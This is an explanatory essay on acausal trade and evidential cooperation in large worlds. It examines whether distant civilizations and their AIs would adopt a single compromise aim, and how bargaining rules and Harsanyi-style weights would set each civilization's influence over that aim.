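# Can we influence an aim that all civilizations come to share through acausal trade or evidential cooperation?

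## What is the shared aim, and why might anyone here be able to influence it?

Acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are two proposed ways for agents to benefit one another without any contact. Both ideas come from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and writers have mostly discussed them as ways for distant civilizations to gain from cooperating. Some of these writers also expect the civilizations that take part to replace their separate goals with a single goal that takes some account of what each of them wants. That single goal is the *shared aim*, and a *participant* is a civilization, or an AI it builds, that takes part.

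If the shared aim depends on what the participants want, changing what one participant wants might change the shared aim. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about humanity's long-term future, raised this possibility in a couple of sentences of a 2024 post. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, made a similar point in passing in 2017. Few people have addressed the question directly, so most of an answer has to come from applying work on related problems.

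### Civilizations that can never meet

Most of the universe is probably out of reach forever, because space is expanding and even a ship that left Earth today at the speed of light would never arrive at most places. How many civilizations live out there depends on unsettled physics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the main possibilities in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). If space is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and has no unusual topology, then it is infinite and holds infinitely many civilizations, including very advanced ones. A finite universe could still be big enough to hold a great many. Some theories of cosmic inflation add a vast number of other universes, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics adds other branches of our own. But Bostrom thinks it is arguably unlikely that the part of the universe we can observe contains any other civilizations.

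Time, as well as distance, can separate civilizations. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, mentions models in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses, so that civilizations in different cycles could never communicate. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any of these possibilities, including a single very large universe.

Measurement cannot settle this argument, since astronomers see only our own region and no instrument can show that its curvature is exactly zero. Oesterheld argues that someone who gives other civilizations only a 50 per cent chance of existing should still plan mostly for the large universe, because their choice would matter more there, where it correlates with many others. The reasoning can reverse for someone who wants to raise average welfare, since one civilization affects the average more when there are few others.

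Cooperation at this distance also requires agents who care about what happens in places they cannot reach. People already care in a similar way about the suffering of strangers abroad or of people long dead, and someone who wants there to be less suffering has no obvious reason to exclude suffering beyond the cosmic horizon. Other preferences cannot be satisfied from a distance. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies, give the example of a distant agent who wants to eat ice cream, which we cannot help with. But if the agent wants there to be green triangles in our part of the universe because it finds the idea funny, we could make some. Bostrom adds that one powerful civilization may care how we act for strategic reasons, because a second one predicts our actions and adjusts its own behaviour to them.

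### Hofstadter's donation game

The argument for helping strangers who can neither thank you nor find out usually starts with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983, which Oesterheld retells in simplified form. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each replies with either C, for "cooperate", or D, for "defect", without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Everyone cares only about their own money. Hofstadter also tells them in the letter that he picked them because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

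If *k* of the other players send C, a player who sends C gets 2*k* dollars and a player who sends D gets 2*k* + 5. Sending D therefore earns a player $5 more, whatever the others do. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. But if all 20 players follow this reasoning, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all sending C.

Oesterheld first supposes that the other 19 players are exact copies of you, in exactly the same situation. You have no physical effect on them, and D still pays $5 more for any fixed set of replies. But they will send whatever you send, so you are choosing between $38 and $5. Oesterheld then lets the copies differ slightly. One has lost a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third gets the letter in Arial instead of Times New Roman. It would be strange if differences this small changed the answer. As the differences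 grow, the correlation weakens, but your decision is still some evidence about what the others will do.

The payoffs determine how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that any other player sends C given that you do, and *r* the probability given that you send D. On average, sending C is worth 38*p* dollars and sending D is worth 38*r* + 5, so C does better if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players instead of 20, a difference of just over a quarter of one percentage point would be enough. This is the main reason a large universe matters to the argument. However, the arithmetic assumes that a single cooperative act benefits everybody, which is true in the cosmic case only to the extent that one act can serve many agents' values.

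Two kinds of influence matter here. An act has *causal influence* when it makes a difference through a chain of physical effects. It has *evidential influence* when it is evidence about what correlated agents choose, with no physical effect on them. The evidential sense is far from ordinary usage, and *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred, 2024), an introduction to ECL, puts the word "influence" in quotation marks when using it that way.

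We can also easily lose evidential influence by learning what others will do. In another of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells you that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further information about theirs, so the argument for C fails. Oesterheld thinks the argument has little force among neighbours on Earth because we usually know a good deal about the people we deal with. We know almost nothing about civilizations beyond the horizon, and nobody will tell us what they choose, so our choices can still give us information about theirs.

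Many philosophers reject this reasoning. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's physical consequences, recommends D even against exact copies, and Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that it has a lot of academic support. Experiments can't settle the dispute, because if you and your copy both cooperate and do well, a causal theorist will reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that you gave up $5. People also don't seem to reason in Hofstadter's way when they play. When he tried a version of the game on his friends, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six cooperated because of a coin flip, and another because he didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

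### Acausal trade and ECL

In Oesterheld's example of the game on a cosmic scale, you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has little of it left. You can keep reducing it, for a gain of 1 by your standards, or build a happy and inventive society, for a gain of 100 by the standards of distant agents who care about other things as well. One distant agent cares about art and interesting events. Her world is full of both, but also of suffering, which she could easily relieve. If she thinks about such choices the way you do, your decision to build the society is evidence that she will relieve the suffering, and you would gain far more from that than you gave up.

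Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) means promoting the values of distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents will do the same. The agents must make decisions in similar ways but want different things, since agents who already wanted the same things would have little to exchange. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) includes both conditions in its definition.

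*Acausal trade* is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each acts on its prediction of what the other would do in return. The agents need not be alike, but each needs a good model of the other, such as a copy of its source code, and each adopts a policy of cooperating only if the other does. Each agent must therefore predict the other's prediction of it, and so on without end. Oesterheld cites work showing that programs with access to each other's code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. Writers still usually apply the idea only to superintelligent AIs, whereas Oesterheld recommends ECL to humans now because it doesn't require a detailed model of anyone.

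The literature uses the terms "acausal trade" and "ECL" in overlapping ways. Oesterheld is willing to treat cooperation through similarity as a special case of acausal trade, in which the participants don't have to do anything to create the correlation. Nguyen and Aldred say the two are typically different, because a trader makes its help conditional on the other's help and a cooperator in ECL does not. The difference affects where any influence over the shared aim would come from. In a trade, other participants respond to their predictions of us, so our influence depends on what they predict about our values. In ECL, they don't respond to us in particular, and our choices matter only as evidence about theirs.

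ECL has a weakness besides the dispute over decision theory. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents may well correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with others. If so, an agent's choice to cooperate is poor evidence that agents with different values, the only ones worth cooperating with, will cooperate too.

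Oesterheld argues that where cooperation works, the participants gain most if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's wants, which is one way they could come to share an aim.

### Cotton-Barratt's two routes

Cotton-Barratt instead came to the subject by asking whether moral views converge. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, lists his post, "Moral ~realism", among readings on whether there is moral truth. In the post, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "convergent morality thesis" that some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would want approximately the same things after ideal reflection, and that these would coincide with what we would end up thinking good. The thesis does not require moral facts independent of what minds want. He puts his credence in it at around 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent in a draft two years older, and calls the figure non-robust.

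The straightforward route to such a result is moral reflection. Cotton-Barratt observes that people who think hard about ethics often reach conclusions that their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and he takes this as some evidence that reflection leads from different starting points towards similar views. He tentatively gives 40 per cent to the possibility that even individual humans reach significantly different views, 15 per cent to convergence among many humans but not with alien minds, and 45 per cent to convergence that includes some aliens. He also proposes to discount the first possibility heavily when making decisions. Dropping it altogether would raise the last to 75 per cent (45 parts in 60), which matches his headline figure. He does not derive that figure this way, and the match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the 75 per cent is a credence about reflection, and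 he has put no number on the other route.

The shared aim would come from the other route, which Cotton-Barratt calls "convoluted". Many minds might reach a common goal through a grand bargain in acausal trade, or through ECL. He finds this possibility "pretty realistic", though he says he does not understand the mechanisms well enough to be confident. He adds that this kind of convergence, unlike the straightforward kind, creates possible ways for actors in our universe to have "some (small) influence" over what everyone converges to.

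He gives little argument for the contrast, but it is not hard to reconstruct. Hofstadter compared reasoning in his game to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. Convergence by reflection would be like that. If minds from many starting points all reach the same conclusion, it does not depend on where any one of them started, and we could affect only whether and when we reach it. The terms of a bargain, however, generally depend on what each party wants. Oesterheld concludes for this reason that the values people give an AI still matter even if it will later join such a compromise, because its original values affect what the compromise ends up being.

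### Is a bargain convergence?

One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post objected to the word "convergence", arguing that people bargain when they have not converged, and that if everybody did converge, acausal trade and ECL would have no role. Cotton-Barratt agreed that straightforward trade between parties who understand their own values is not convergence. But he suspected that agents who observe "the host" might let what they see influence their own moral reflection, and he was not sure that convergence and trade can be clearly separated. By "the host", Cotton-Barratt, who commented on Bostrom's draft, probably means what Bostrom calls the cosmic host, the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale.

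The commenter is closer to ordinary usage. Bostrom himself lists developing similar preferences separately from coordination among parties whose preferences differ, and Will MacAskill, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, likewise treats convergence on the best ethics and compromise between very different moral views as separate possibilities. The objection also shows a limit on our influence, because the more reflection leads participants to agree before bargaining, the less they have left to bargain over and the less anyone can change the shared aim.

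The shared aim is the goal that participants pursue, whether or not they would have chosen it for its own sake, so influencing it remains possible in either case. Their reason for pursuing it does affect how durable the goal would be. An AI that had joined only for the gains might find out that no other civilizations exist, and Oesterheld notes that it could then stop spending resources on them. That discovery would not give the same reason to stop to an AI that had come to hold the common values as its own.

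Cotton-Barratt's remark doesn't establish that anyone here can influence the shared aim, which would require three things. First, enough participants have to cooperate and settle on one goal rather than many separate deals, or there will be no shared aim. Second, the aim's content has to respond to what we do here. It might not, because other participants might already have fixed the terms, or might have no way to take account of what we in particular want. Third, the effect has to be large enough to be worth someone's effort. The argument from the donation game bears only on the first condition. The contrast between reflection and bargaining bears on the second, but not on the size of the effect, which Cotton-Barratt calls "small" without giving an estimate.

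## How could agents who never meet come to pursue one aim?

Agents can cooperate without coming to share an aim. Two neighbours can swap eggs for firewood for years without either coming to want what the other wants, and distant civilizations might likewise do favours for particular others. The argument that they would settle on a single aim started from the idea that very capable agents might find it more efficient to combine their goals than to keep trading.

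### Merging instead of trading

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, suggested in 2008 that AIs wanting to cooperate might do better to merge than to trade. A year later a commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, extended the idea to agents who can never meet. The commenter, evidently Dai again, asked whether, if possible worlds can trade, all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents should make one global trade and "adopt a single set of preferences that represents a compromise". Issa Rice quotes the comment without naming its author in Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on a later essay. The comment appears under a post of Dai's, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009, and the attribution to Dai rests on the commenter calling the post's subject his own original interest.

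He started with two AIs in the same world that know each other's code. If each gives up its own goals for a common set, expecting the other to do the same, they have in effect cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of Hofstadter's game. The case for a common set of goals still holds if the AIs are in different possible worlds and each can only work out that the other might exist, as long as both do so. Repeating this step with more and more agents, or making one trade among all of them at once, would leave them all with the same preferences. The repetition is the weak point, because a series of deals leads to one common goal only if it doesn't stop early.

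Dai added that the common preferences might not amount to maximizing expected utility. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it, and under standard decision theory, the agent picks the option with the highest average utility, given the probabilities. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) shows that two AIs that both follow this rule may refuse to merge into a third that follows it, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. For example, if two equally strong AIs want the same indivisible object, both might accept a merged AI that tosses a coin for it, while neither might accept one that gives it to the other. The merged AI that tosses the coin would break the rule, because an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

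By 2012 people on the forum were discussing a version that fits the cosmic case more closely. Suppose many civilizations build AIs that are *updateless*, meaning they follow the policy that looked best before they learned their own situation. The AIs start with very different goals because their makers evolved under different conditions. Each studies what kinds of planets there are and how life could develop on them to estimate a probability distribution over the others' goals. Since the universe is large, each expects a great many trading partners and bargains away most of its influence over its own region. Its starting goals then have a small but nonzero effect on what it does there, and all the AIs act as if they had one combined utility function. One early complaint was that this is a poor trade.

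The best-known statement of the idea is probably Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-serious essay published on April Fools' Day. Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. A war would waste resources and could wreck what both are fighting over, and there is little point in fighting if both can predict who would win. They could divide the universe, but Alexander thinks a "values handshake" would suit them better. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each rewrites itself to want paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Because they now share one goal, they can use every resource for whatever it suits best, and a third party would face them as a single opponent.

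Alexander then applies the handshake to superintelligences in universes that cannot affect one another. Each works out which others probably exist and how they would negotiate, and all of them join a pact to replace their own values with a set based on the average of everyone's. Alexander thinks this would be more efficient than arranging every possible trade. He also thinks joining is always better than staying out, so "every sane superintelligence" should join.

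The analogy is imperfect because the figure of 60 per cent comes from the odds in a war, and civilizations that can't reach each other can't fight one. The terms of their agreement must depend on something else. AIs that meet might also be able to check that the other has really rewritten itself, while AIs in separate universes can only predict it. Alexander identifies the resulting aim with the moral law, at least as utilitarians understand it. Rice finds it plausible that many or most superintelligences will follow something like a universal law but expects it to look mostly alien to us. If most civilizations fail to give their AIs the goals they intended, the average will include those unintended goals instead of the ones that naturally evolve.

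### Oesterheld's weighted sum

Oesterheld formalizes the argument, starting with the difficulty that players may face different choices, whereas in Hofstadter's game everyone faces the same one. In his example, three players make strongly correlated decisions. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. They know each other's tastes but can't talk, and each may send one box of cake to each of the others.

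If player 1 got one strawberry cake and two vanilla cakes, player 2 got one strawberry cake, and player 3 got two vanilla cakes, all three would be better off than if they had kept what they had. But infinitely many other divisions would also make everyone better off. So even if you know that the others think as you do, you can't work out from that what to put in the boxes or what to expect in return.

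In principle, each player should choose the action with the best expected result, taking into account everything the action implies about the others. Oesterheld doesn't think anyone can calculate this directly when the players' situations differ. He proposes instead that the players adopt a *compromise utility function* and each carry out their part of the plan it ranks highest. A general criterion like this depends less on each player's circumstances, so it is easier to tell what one player's adopting it implies about the others.

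He places one main requirement on the function: if every participant likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. This sounds nearly empty. But a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 (with an error in the proof, which others later put right) shows that the compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum,

U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + …

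with one term for each of the *N* participants. Here U is the compromise utility function, u₁ is the first participant's utility function, and λ₁ is its *weight*, a number of zero or more that fixes how much it counts in the sum.

Here is roughly why the theorem holds. If all participants are indifferent between two gambles, the compromise must be too, so it can depend only on each participant's expected utility. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles gives every participant the average of their two expected utilities, and it must also give the compromise the average of its own two. In general, only a sum of the participants' expected utilities with fixed weights behaves this way.

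This last step assumes that the compromise itself maximizes expected utility. Dai doubted that merging AIs would insist on that. Participants who want coin tosses for fairness might share an aim that no weighted sum describes.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. A participant could give itself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which would be no compromise. Oesterheld argues against favouring oneself with an example of two participants in symmetrical positions. Each must choose between a gain of *x* for itself and a slightly larger gain, *x* + ε, for the other. If both choose the larger gain, each gets *x* + ε instead of *x*.

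Suppose each participant weights its own utility at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4. Each will help the other only if 0.4(*x* + ε) is more than 0.6*x*, so ε has to be more than half of *x*. With *x* = 10 and ε = 1, both participants keep their 10 when they could have had 11 each. Any bias towards oneself has this effect if ε is small enough. Two participants with biased weights would also have a reason to keep trading until the bias was gone.

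Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that biased weights are always wasteful, but had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved it for an important class of cases, those in which utilities add up across regions and the boundary of what each participant can achieve is smooth. In these cases, participants who maximize different weighted sums always end up with an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. A participant's weights amount to an exchange rate between its own utility and everyone else's. If two participants use different rates, each can give up a little of what the other values more highly at the margin, and both gain. If the boundary has a kink, however, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice, and nothing is wasted.

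The theorem requires everybody to use the same weights, but the weights need not be fair. If all participants agreed to give 90 per cent of the total weight to one of them, the result would be just as efficient. An efficient result can also leave some participants worse off. Suppose the cake players maximise the sum of their utilities, counting a cake of a player's less favoured flavour as 1. Player 2 then gets all the strawberry cake, player 1 gets all the vanilla, and player 3, who started with a cake, gets none. Player 3 would have no reason to take part, so the rule for setting the weights matters a great deal.

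Oesterheld also explains how participants could pursue a single sum without communicating. Suppose that what happens in each region adds a separate amount to a participant's utility, as it does for someone who wants the greatest total happiness. The compromise then also splits into one part for each region. For each action open to it, a participant works out how much the action would be worth to every participant, multiplies each value by that participant's weight and adds the results. The action with the highest total is best regardless of what the others do.

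Some values don't add up like this. One participant might care about the average happiness of all beings, or want someone somewhere to prove a certain theorem but not care about a second proof. To serve such values well, participants need some knowledge of what others are doing, and a plan that would be perfect if everyone followed it could go badly wrong if some don't. Even where values do add up, participants need to use the same weights and have roughly the same idea of what everyone wants.

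### Isn't this just trade?

An economist could object that acausal trade isn't special in this respect. The Coase theorem implies that perfect ordinary bargaining also leads the parties to maximize a single welfare function, in which each party's weight depends on what it owned at the start. Yet we wouldn't say that a baker and her customers have come to share an aim by trading.

The reply is correct about the outcome, but the parties reach it differently in the two cases. A baker doesn't need to care why anyone wants bread. She can pursue her own ends throughout, using prices to decide what to bake and spending her earnings on things she wants. Civilizations beyond each other's horizons have no common prices and can't send each other anything, so one can serve another's goals only by acting on those goals in its own region. It therefore has to include them in its own decisions, whereas in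 a market the welfare function may exist only in the economist's description.

### One pact or many?

Alexander's claim that every superintelligence would join the same pact is harder to defend. Rice points out that two of them might make a pact only with each other. Treutlein's theorem implies that a universe of separate pacts with different weights would usually miss out on some gains. But a group may still prefer its own pact if joining the larger one would mean giving up too much.

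Treutlein takes this problem seriously because ECL has no moment at which everyone must accept or reject a single proposal, so any subgroup can leave a compromise if it would do better. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing a compromise, sometimes gives a subgroup reason to leave. Whether a stable compromise exists, meaning one that no subgroup would leave, depends on how the remaining participants would respond. At least one always exists if utilities add up across regions and those who leave expect the worst response the others could make while still pursuing their own interests efficiently. But if the others would go back to maximizing their own values, there may be none. Cooperation between two participants can also leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

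Participants may also have different beliefs about who else exists. In one of Treutlein's models, two types of civilization divide their resources between their own values and those of the other type. The less confident each type is that other civilizations belong to the other type, the less it invests in the other type's values and the less it expects in return. Both effects reduce the gains from trade. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, the gains shrink roughly with the square of that confidence. If utility grows with the logarithm, they shrink more slowly. Two civilizations that consider each other very improbable would therefore do little for each other, even if both were willing to cooperate.

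Some agents might never join any pact. Rice cites an argument that an AI built on causal decision theory would not turn itself into an updateless one, even if it could rewrite its own code. It would instead become what decision theorists call "son-of-CDT". Roughly, such an agent cooperates only with those whose predictions of it were physically caused by its rewriting itself, which excludes civilizations beyond the horizon. Rice concludes that universes ruled by such AIs would be isolated "pockets" that superintelligences elsewhere don't care about, because they can't influence the pockets acausally. That may go a little too far, since an agent that wants less suffering everywhere would still care about suffering in a pocket, but it would gain nothing by bargaining over it. Rice also doubts that a single AI would control each universe. If several compete for control, one might join a pact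 while its rivals stay out.

These outsiders make the group smaller but don't break it up. Oesterheld shows that, in a simplified symmetrical case, a participant's reason to cooperate depends on how many agents' choices correlate with its own, not on how many others defect.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry on acausal trade, trade works only if the weaker side can do something worthwhile for the stronger. ECL has no such condition. Oesterheld thinks we should help participants who can't help us, because our choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can help us but whom we can't help. If that is right, ECL could bring weak civilizations into a compromise that acausal trade would leave them out of.

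### Predicting minds and guessing values

Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, rejects acausal trade altogether, arguing against both perfect and imperfect simulations of other universes. A perfect simulation would be qualitatively identical to a real universe and so, Heinen argues, would itself be real. But Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate, so an AI could not observe the simulation it was running and would learn nothing from it. An imperfect simulation would drift from the original over time, and the AI could not detect the drift. An AI also can't keep up with a simulation of something more complex than itself, so the AIs would have to agree on a limit to their complexity. They could reach that agreement only through acausal trade, which is what is in question.

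The argument about perfect simulations fails. A simulation runs on its host's own hardware, so the host can read the results however closely they resemble something far away, even though two universes can't communicate if no physical process connects them. The argument about imperfect simulations does count against Alexander, whose superintelligences work out exactly what happens at each moment in other universes. But ECL needs no simulation, and a trader only has to predict whether the other would keep to a certain kind of bargain. One can often predict what a program will do by reasoning about its code without running it.

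Finding out what the others want is a bigger obstacle. An AI that has never observed an alien has to infer alien goals from theory, and the goals it infers must be definite enough to act on. Even an improbable goal can matter if enough AIs would hold it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain goal exists, but a million AIs hold it if it does, the expected number of AIs with that goal is 1,000. These figures are invented, and we have no way yet to replace them with real ones.

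Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about other participants' values by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape what creatures care about. He also notes that a value system will influence our decisions less if we are very unsure of its content, even if we give it a high weight. For example, if we can't tell whether a civilization wants more music or less, its values give us no reason to make music, however heavily we weight them.

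A comment under *acausal normalcy*, a post about acausal trade, argues that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) implies one optimal compromise morality, and that the writer's own values should affect their actions only very slightly, as one sample among countless others. But each participant has a different sample as evidence and knows different things about physics and biology. Even if they all accept the same formula and weights for the compromise, they may disagree about which values it includes.

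Treutlein's theorem implies that such disagreements would normally leave participants worse off, because they would in effect be maximizing different sums. A single aim is therefore an ideal that participants approach as their estimates improve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL) says participants would follow a common compromise utility function under idealized conditions. Where their situations differ, it recommends thinking in terms of rules of thumb for cooperating.

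### One aim, different goods

Parts of the universe would still look different even if all civilizations shared exactly the same aim. Rice expects the universal law to contain many conditional rules, such as a rule that anyone whose universe has a certain resource should use it in a certain way. Regions might be suited to very different uses, especially if other universes have other physical laws, and participants who maximize a common sum would have each region specialize.

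Suppose Alice wants there to be as many widgets as possible, in any universe, and Bob wants the same for diamonds. Each controls a universe with 100 units of resources. In Alice's universe a unit makes one widget or three diamonds, and in Bob's it makes three widgets or one diamond. If each pursues only their own goal, Alice makes 100 widgets and Bob makes 100 diamonds. If both give widgets and diamonds equal weight, Alice makes 300 diamonds and Bob makes 300 widgets. Each then gets three times as much of what they want, all of it in the other's universe.

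Alexander's 60-40 mix differs from a weighted sum. If a paperclip counts for 0.6 and a thumbtack for 0.4, a resource should go into paperclips unless it could make more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks. If every resource could make equal numbers of either, maximizing the sum would mean making only paperclips. A 60-40 split would then be best only if the value of additional paperclips and thumbtacks diminished at the right rate, for instance if utility grew with the logarithm of the number made.

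The aim can also change without anybody's behaviour changing. Let *w* be the weight on a widget and 1 − *w* the weight on a diamond. Alice should make diamonds as long as 3(1 − *w*) is greater than *w*, which holds for any *w* below 0.75. Bob should make widgets for any *w* above 0.25. Between these limits, the weight has no effect on either universe, and Alice and Bob could use different weights without losing anything, as in Treutlein's exception for kinks. Moving *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the shared aim considerably without changing what either of them makes, while a tiny increase past 0.75 would switch all of Alice's universe to widgets.

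## How much would one civilization's values count?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much weight each civilization's values get in the shared aim, so any estimate of our influence depends on a further rule for setting the weights. The theorem allows a civilization to have no weight, and so no effect on the aim, or to have half the total weight, so that changing its values could change the aim a great deal.

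*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) notes that most applied welfare analysis in economics rests on Harsanyi's weighted average, and argues that this approach may overlook important questions of distribution. Civilizations would find it hard to ignore those questions, because those that expected to lose could refuse to cooperate.

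### Equal weights need a common scale

Harsanyi, writing about human societies, proposed weighting everyone equally. Oesterheld sees some appeal in this, since people who didn't yet know which civilization they would belong to, or how many resources it would have, might want every civilization to count the same. With *N* participants, each would have 1/*N* of the total weight.

However, utility functions have no natural scale. In the cake example, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, so we can write her utility as 4 for each strawberry cake and 1 for each vanilla cake, or as 400 and 100. She will make the same choices either way, but if we add her utility to the other players', the second version gives her a hundred times as much effect on the total. "Equal weights" is therefore undefined until we choose a scale for each participant, and that choice determines how much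 each participant's values count.

Range normalization is a common way to pick the weights. It gives each participant's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. The method can't handle a participant whose utility has no upper limit. Oesterheld's more serious objection is that some participants would be better off staying out. If a beggar and a millionaire want different things and their preferences count equally, the millionaire has to spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return, so she would refuse, at least once she knew she was the millionaire.

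Range normalization can also favour one of two equally powerful agents. Suppose the first agent wants a state of the world that is rarely attainable and cares only slightly about anything else. The second divides all outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. Most decisions will then favour the second agent, because the first rarely has more than a small fraction of a unit at stake. An agent that knows it will benefit from range normalization has a selfish reason to accept it, so its acceptance is poor evidence that agents who would lose will accept it too.

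### Dividing 120 units

An invented example shows how far the rules can differ. Suppose A brings 90 units of resources to a compromise and B brings 10, and cooperation raises the total from 100 to 120. A unit is equally useful to both, and they can divide the total however they like. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the division that maximizes the product of their gains, so each gains 10.

| Rule | A gets | B gets |
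|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 90 | 10 |
| Equal split | 60 | 60 |
| Nash bargaining | 100 | 20 |
| In proportion to resources | 108 | 12 |

A would lose 30 units from an equal split, so A would refuse, like the millionaire. Neither is worse off if B gets between 10 and 30 units, but that range still allows a lot of disagreement. The disagreement grows as B's contribution shrinks. If B brought one unit and A brought 99, Nash bargaining would give B 11 units, while proportional division would give it 1.2.

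As with Alexander's 60-40 mix, these shares need not equal the weights in the compromise utility function. They are equal if each participant's utility grows with the logarithm of the resources it gets. B's weight would then have to be 50, 17 and 10 per cent to produce the three cooperative divisions in the table. If utility grew in direct proportion to resources, no weights would single out any of these divisions.

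### Does an equal say get everyone to join?

Variance normalization rescales each utility function so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an "equal say". Under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, each participant is then equally likely to change which option comes out best. The agent who longs for a rare state gets more weight than under range normalization, because that agent's utility barely varies across most outcomes and is therefore scaled up.

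But an equal say ignores what each participant contributes, and the millionaire would object to it for the same reason as before. Treutlein gives an example in which one player can give the other 3 units by giving up 1 of its own, while the second player has nothing useful to offer in return. Under variance normalization, the first player should make the gift anyway.

This is not quite a fair test, because no deal could have benefited the first player, but the problem remains even when both players could gain. Suppose the second player can give the first half a unit without losing anything, and we measure the spread over the four possible combinations of choices. The first player's gift of 3 units is worth 2 standard deviations to the second, while the first loses about 1.8, so the rule still recommends it. If both give, the first player ends up half a unit worse off. If it had instead made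 its gift with a probability of one in four, both players would have expected to gain.

### Equal gains or proportional gains?

Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give every participant the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires a way to compare one participant's gain with another's. But a mistake in that comparison would only change who gains more, whereas a mistake with equal weights could leave someone worse off than without the compromise.

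Participants would also have to agree on a baseline for measuring gains. They could compare the compromise with a world in which nobody cooperates, or with one in which everybody except that participant cooperates. Suitable weights may also not exist. For example, if three players share only two kinds of cake, maximizing any weighted sum of their values leaves at least one player with nothing, unless there are ties.

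Dividing the gains equally among participants might also be a mistake. A participant who knows that another with exactly the same values has already joined may have little to gain by joining as well, because those values already count in the compromise. Oesterheld therefore thinks that gains should probably be proportional to the resources that a value system contributes. In the example with 120 units, A would get 18 of the 20 extra units and B would get 2, which would bring B's total to 12.

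But a participant's importance to the deal can differ from its resources. Oesterheld mentions one measure of importance, the Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant adds across all the orders in which the participants could join. B adds 10 units if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 20, the same as its share under Nash bargaining. Although B has few resources, A can't get any of the extra 20 units without it.

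### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein argues for choosing the outcome first and working out the weights afterwards. The Nash solution suits this approach because it chooses the outcome with the largest product of the participants' gains, which requires no common scale for utility. Multiplying one participant's utility by 100 makes the product 100 times as large for every outcome, so the ranking doesn't change. The rule considers only outcomes that leave every participant at least as well off as without a deal.

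Participants who can't communicate also need a rule that they can all expect one another to choose. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is simple, follows from plausible axioms and is likely to be among the first that economists in other civilizations discover. But Treutlein concedes that its prominence on Earth may be partly an accident, since it was the first solution published and Nash is famous.

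In one of Treutlein's models, three-quarters of civilizations are of one type and a quarter are of another, and both types get diminishing returns from resources. The Nash solution, adjusted for how common each type is, raises the common type's expected utility from 0.75 to about 0.92 and the rare type's from 0.25 to about 0.39. These figures imply that the outcome maximizes a weighted sum of the two types' utilities in which the rare type has about 30 per cent of the weight, slightly more than its share of the population.

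The main alternative to the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives all participants the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for. The two solutions differ in how much a value system's share depends on the number of agents who hold it. If two agents with identical values and one with different values divide a surplus of one unit, the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the pair's values. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them half, and would still give them half if a million agents held them. Treutlein considers this a flaw. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a civilization also could not increase its values' share by persuading others to adopt them.

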